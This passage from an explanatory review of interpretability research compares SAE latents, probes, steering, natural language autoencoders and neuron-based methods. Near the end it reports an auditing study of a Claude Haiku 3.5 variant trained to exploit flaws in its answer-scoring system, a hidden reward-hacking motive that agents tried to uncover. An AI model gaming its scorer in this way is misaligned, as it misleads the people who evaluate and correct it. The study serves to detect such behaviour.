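| Unit | Consistency | Extra accuracy lost, as a share of the original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
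| Single neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Circuits of latents were fairly specific but inconsistent. Most of their advantage over neurons in consistency came from addition, where their consistency was 41%, compared with 2% to 5% for the science questions and Boolean logic. But they needed only about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits, an average of 226 against 2,242.

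The task about two people shows that a circuit can be misleading. Ablating the 256 latents that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ from example to example.

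Absorption and splitting could both lower consistency, because they can cause different latents to carry the same general feature on different words. However, SAEs with four times as many latents had much the same consistency on the three tasks tested, so finer splitting probably isn't the main cause. Consistency may also be low simply because the examples need different information, since two science questions can have little in common beyond their format.

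### Latents against simpler tools

A probe on the activations is usually the better choice for detecting a concept that someone can name in advance, as it was in the protein model discussed earlier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on latents did not outperform classifiers trained on the original activations, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled (as summarised in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva et al., 2026).

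Latents can't contain more information than the activations they are computed from, so they can add little to a probe trained on plenty of data. With few examples, they might have helped by limiting the probe to a ready-made list of concepts. The poor results with scarce data therefore count more heavily against using latents for probing.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts, tests detection and steering. Four simpler methods beat the SAE at detection. They included a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. For steering, prompting the model to mention the concept and fine-tuning the model both worked better than raising a latent's value.

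A language model gives each steered response three grades from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any grade of 0 makes the overall score 0. A response can therefore score 0 if the steering is too weak to introduce the concept or so strong that it ruins the sentence.

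Jørgensen and Hansen argue that much of the failure came from poor labels and a poor choice of latents. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the latents that fired on those posts. Their matching score penalises unexpected firings heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, one unexpected firing lowers the score about as much as ten missed ones. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check on the latent's likely effect, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

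On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but worse than prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the grade for including the concept. Dropping the check on likely effects changed the results only modestly, so a good match between a latent's firings and the tags was itself a useful guide to what the latent would do. SAEs with a higher L0 worked about as well.

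This is good evidence that some latents both fit a label and have the effect it suggests. It doesn't show that a typical latent does, because the comparison was between 50 carefully selected latents and 100 random ones with their Neuronpedia labels. Simple tags also made the task easier, and prompting improved with them too. Steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses a latent this way, because the experiments fixed its value at up to 575 on every token, which may be far from anything in ordinary text. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as a controlled form of damage.

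### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering start with a concept that someone supplies, but they argue that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts. Their examples include finding what makes people click on a headline, what distinguishes the parties' speeches in Congress, and what a model represents when it adds two numbers. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand, even if it is a familiar one such as surprise.

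A probe cannot substitute for an SAE because training a probe requires examples of a chosen concept. An SAE learns thousands of candidate latents without labels, and researchers can search them for those that predict an outcome.

How faithful the latents must be depends on what researchers want to discover. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can identify such headlines in new data and test the idea directly. The latent is then useful even if it missed some protests or the language model never used it. But an explanation of how a model adds numbers is a claim about the model's computation, so it requires evidence that the model uses the latent. A plausible interpretation can easily be wrong, as it was for the supposed reasoning latents that fired on a few inserted words.

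A search can also miss a concept that has no latent. This happened in an auditing experiment at Anthropic that compared SAEs with a newer method based on written explanations.

### Explanations written in plain language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. Both copies are first trained on summaries of the text, because without this step some runs ended in gibberish that still allowed an accurate reconstruction.

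The explanations don't need a fixed dictionary or separate labels, but they may still be unfaithful. The reconstructions explain only 60% to 80% of the variance. The explanations also contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Claims about the input are easy to check, unlike claims about the model's thinking.

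To test whether the model used what an explanation described, the researchers studied Claude Opus 4.6 completing a rhyming couplet. The explanation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed the explanation's theme from rabbits to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the original activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. This supports the explanation, but a failed edit might mean that the explanation was wrong, the reconstruction was poor or the plan was also stored elsewhere.

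The model that writes the explanations is also a new source of error, because it is capable enough to add an inference that the original model never made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the risk is limited because the explaining model receives only one activation and not the whole text.

In the auditing experiment, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with the explanations but no access to the training data found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The SAE had latents for particular habits that resulted from the training, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them. It had been trained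 on general text, where such a concept is presumably rare. This was a discovery task, so the result counts against the argument of Peng, Movva and colleagues, at least for rare concepts.

The explanations take a lot of compute, at hundreds of generated tokens per activation, and the researchers treat them as hypotheses to check by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum even though a rigged calculator had returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers checked this by tracing the influence of SAE latents, and found that latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the original question.

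### Returning to the model's own neurons

The AI company Goodfire proposes to do without a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues study the neurons in the MLP layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, judging by which parts of the model drove them and which used their output.

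In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes.

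Unlike SAE latents, neurons are already part of the model, so they don't depend on the seed used to train an SAE, and keeping all of them leaves no reconstruction error. A neuron's output also feeds directly into the rest of the model's computation, whereas a direction found by an SAE might not affect that computation at all.

The labels still need testing. Tigges and colleagues report that descriptions predict whether a neuron fires in a passage with 95% accuracy, but they compared against random text, which contains few passages that almost fit a description. Their descriptions also work best for strong activations. Cammarata's neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, much as the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded weakly to other landmarks. A neuron with a clear role may still matter on only some examples of a task. The low consistency of neuron circuits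 in Gemma suggests this, although that model is much smaller than the ones Goodfire studied.
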